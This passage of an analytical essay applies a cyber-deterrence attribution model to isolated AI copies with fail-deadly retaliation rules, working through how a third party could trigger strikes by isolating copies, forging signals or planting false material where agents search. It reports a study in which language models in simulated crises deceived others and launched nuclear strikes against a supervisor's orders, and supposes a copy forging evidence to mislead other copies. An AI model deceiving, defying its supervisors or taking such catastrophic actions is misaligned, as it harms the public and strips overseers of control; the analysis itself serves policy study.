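The model that Baliga and colleagues built for cyber conflict shows what happens when a defender cannot be sure who attacked. It has one defender and several potential attackers:

1. Chance may give one of the attackers an opportunity. That attacker knows what it would gain and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of some code. The signal may also suggest that nothing has happened.
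3. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The defender can see an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure) or blame the wrong party (a misidentification). Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet computer worm for over a year while it damaged Iranian centrifuges. When hackers broke into American military computers in 1998, investigators at first suspected Iraq, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

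Retaliation costs its target 1. The defender gains y from hitting the guilty party, but if it hits an innocent one, it gets y − 1, which is a loss. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile when

β > 1 − y.

With y = 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure.

The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose two suspects, A and B, have equally many opportunities to attack and take 20 per cent of them. The defender detects every attack and has no false alarms, but its evidence points to the culprit only 80 per cent of the time. When the evidence points to B, there is an 80 per cent chance that B is guilty, and the defender retaliates.

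Now suppose A becomes more aggressive and attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities. Many more of A's attacks will now look like B's. When the evidence points to B, the chance that B is guilty is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 per cent.

This is too low for the defender to retaliate, although neither B's behaviour nor the quality of the evidence has changed. B could triple its rate of attack, to 60 per cent, before the defender was again sure enough to retaliate. As B attacks more, A becomes slightly less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model still has a single equilibrium, and that if any attacker becomes more aggressive, none attacks less often.

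Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In one example, the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that appears in some of an enemy's attacks. When the code is absent, the defender is more inclined to think the alarm is false. The enemy knows this, so its rate of attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, never weakens deterrence in the model.

### Copies that attribute an attack alone

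The defender in this model has all the evidence in one place, while separated copies would each have only part of it. Suppose a country has suffered one attack, A and B are equally likely culprits, and two isolated copies each have a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the clues are independent, they point to different culprits 32 per cent of the time. When that happens, one copy is 80 per cent sure that A is guilty, and the other is 80 per cent sure that B is. If each copy retaliates when it is at least 75 per cent sure, they will hit both countries, though only one of them attacked. If they had compared clues, they would have put the chances at 50 per cent each and held back.

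With ten such copies, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one blames the innocent country. A third party that wants a wider war could therefore benefit from scattering contradictory clues, without having to build one convincing story.

Copies with the same weights are also likely to start with the same suspicions. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to let one attacker imitate the others. They found that, other things being equal, the imitator copies an aggressive attacker more often than a peaceful one, and one whose attacks are easy to recognise more often than one whose attacks are obscure. A third party trying to fool a thousand AI copies might need to learn only one set of suspicions, whereas human officers might disagree about who the most likely enemy is.

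### Why a sure response to isolation rewards whoever causes it

Fail-deadly copies retaliate against an enemy if they are cut off, which deters the enemy from isolating them. But this also gives a third party that wants the enemy to suffer a reason to isolate them. The more reliably isolation leads to retaliation, the more the third party can expect to gain.

Suppose a third party would gain 100 from a war between two rivals. It loses 5 by isolating one side's copies, and has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed and losing another 200. Its expected loss is 5 + (0.2 × 200) = 45. If r is the probability that isolated copies strike the rival, its expected gain is 100 × r, so the plot is worthwhile when r is above 45 per cent. If the copies always do nothing when isolated, r is zero and the third party gains nothing from the plot.

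This result reverses one conclusion of Baliga and colleagues' model, in which a defender that is more willing to retaliate faces fewer attacks because every attacker fears retaliation. The attackers in that model gain nothing when retaliation falls on someone else, whereas an instigator wants that to happen.

In principle, a designer could choose a chance of retaliation, r, that is high enough to deter the enemy but too low to tempt the third party. With the figures used earlier, an enemy that would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation is deterred once r reaches 20 per cent, so any r between 20 and 45 per cent would work. But if the chance of exposure were only 5 per cent, the third party's expected cost would fall to 15, and no value of r would meet both conditions.

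The middle course also fails if both rivals rely on isolated copies. Johnson describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party makes each side believe that the other has attacked it. Suppose each side's copies have a 30 per cent chance of striking when isolated, and the two sides decide independently. If the third party isolates both, the chance that at least one side strikes is 51 per cent. Even if isolating both sides takes twice the resources, the plot is worthwhile when this chance is above 50 per cent.

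Keeping the retaliation rule secret is of limited help, because a rule hidden from third parties can't deter an enemy either. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender with poor attribution can sometimes deter an attacker by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. A third party could also read those signals.

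### How strong are the replies?

The calculation assumes that isolation alone triggers a strike. Copies that also require evidence of an attack would be harder to fool. If a third party had a 30 per cent chance of forging each of three independent signals, it would forge all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. This is the best reply to the argument. The danger depends on how likely the copies are to strike after a forged attack, so a good design would keep that probability low while keeping them likely to strike after a real one.

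But the signals have to be independent of the third party as well as of each other. Sensors that never fail together by accident may still send their data through one network that an intruder can control. The earlier calculation of how strong silence is as evidence assumed that outages and false alarms happen by chance, but a third party can make them coincide. It can also wait for a real outage and forge only the other signals needed to trigger retaliation.

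Johnson notes that an attack on a nuclear command network would require rehearsals and detailed knowledge of the system, its backups and its procedures, which puts it beyond less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower that barrier. A firm's network would be a much easier target, so catalytic conflict between companies' agents may be the more immediate concern.

Iklé objected that a small power would risk destruction if anyone discovered its plot. That risk is a powerful deterrent for a government with cities to lose, but a weaker one for a terrorist group that welcomes chaos, which is the case that worries Johnson. AI agents acting for themselves might have no territory to threaten. Even if investigators identified the culprit after a month, copies that retaliated within an hour would already have started the war.

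No confirmed catalytic nuclear war has occurred. But if the risk had been 2 per cent a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of having none in 77 years. From this record, a very high risk is unlikely, but we can't tell a small risk from a moderate one. The record also comes from a period in which people made the decisions and could usually telephone someone first. During the intrusions of 1998, the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. It sent a team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, and found the real culprits without attacking Iraq over the intrusions.

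### Deception by AI in a crisis

Johnson argues that AI makes catalytic war more plausible because it makes convincing lies easier to produce. In one of his four fictional scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake video of a second state's commanders planning a surprise attack. The hackers leak it into the AI system that a third state uses to analyse intelligence. In another, someone floods social media with false satellite images of missile launchers on the move.

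Some real cases are less dramatic. According to Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a website falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the story was false. In 2017, fake phone and social media alerts told American military personnel to leave South Korea. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, some Indian news outlets reported a deepfake in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft.

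None of these fakes is known to have caused a military strike. They show that false reports can reach officials and journalists during a crisis, but not that such reports can start a war. The 2016 story did not use a deepfake. Johnson's scenarios are illustrations, and he calls for wargames to test how much such deception would affect decisions.

Copies could be easier to deceive than a ministry if they search for news on their own. Schroeder de Witt (2025) warns in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that AI agents can mislead each other by manipulating an environment they share, such as a market or a social network. So a third party might deceive a copy without breaking into it, by planting false material where the copy looks for information. He adds that nobody yet knows how much performance agents that communicate in ordinary language would lose by being made secure. A copy that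 accepted only signed messages in a fixed format would be harder to mislead, but it would also miss most of the evidence that could expose a lie.

The deceiver could be an AI agent too. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who put 12 language models into simulated crises. Without being instructed to, the models deceived others and took catastrophic actions, including launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. The simulations used models that are now old, among them GPT-4o and o1, so they provide little evidence of how often a current model would behave this way. But a copy trying to bring about a strike could forge evidence to mislead its fellow copies, and a threshold rule would then count their honest mistakes as approval.

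### Delay, attribution and direct contact

A third party has a harder task if retaliation is delayed, because it must keep up the deception for longer. If it has a 70 per cent chance of blocking communications through each day, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of blocking them for a week. Jamming for that long also gives investigators more chances to find the source. But delay helps only if it brings new evidence, and a copy whose only source of information is a faulty sensor will know little more after a week than after an hour.

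A copy should also have to identify the attacker before striking, because knowing that an attack has happened does not establish who launched it. If a copy is 95 per cent sure of an attack and, assuming there was one, 80 per cent sure that a certain country was responsible, the chance that the country attacked is only 76 per cent. A rule that names the enemy in advance does not account for the uncertainty about who attacked. The Furtherance instructions, which called for strikes on both the Soviet Union and China whichever of them had attacked, would have made it much easier for an instigator to provoke retaliation against either country.

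If a defender demands strong attribution before it retaliates, an attacker who hides well may escape punishment. Baliga and colleagues also studied a defender that can commit in advance, as a coordinator does when it gives copies their instructions. In one of their examples, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the signal is clear or ambiguous. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after a clear signal and never after an ambiguous one, and it suffers fewer attacks. Their article *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* accordingly advises the United States to respond firmly when it has the right information and to accept that it can't retaliate against every attack. For copies, silence would count as an ambiguous signal.

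Few isolated copies could meet a strict standard of attribution. They would need forensic evidence, intelligence from other countries and a way to question the suspect, all of which require contact with the outside world. A rule requiring attribution before retaliation would therefore usually work like a fail-safe default.

Direct contact between rivals can stop a misunderstanding from escalating. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, and the United States ordered carrier aircraft to the scene. The White House used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that they would not mistake the flight for an intervention.

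A rival's denial is weaker evidence, because a guilty government would deny the attack too. Johnson expects denials to be ignored in a tense crisis. The rival would be more convincing if it took a step that a guilty government would probably avoid, such as letting observers count its missiles or sharing its own warning data. Governments could agree on such steps in peacetime. But Fujimoto and Benz caution that nobody has a test for AI systems comparable to the neutron measurements. A government would find it harder to show that its AI copies would stay idle than to show that its missiles were still in their silos.

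The hotline also connects only leaders, so it wouldn't reach isolated copies. Two rivals could prepare for this by agreeing on a message stating that neither has attacked the other, valid only if both governments sign it. No third party could forge it without both sets of keys, and a copy that received it could safely stand down. But a third party could jam the message, and until it got through, the copy would follow whatever default its designer had chosen for silence.
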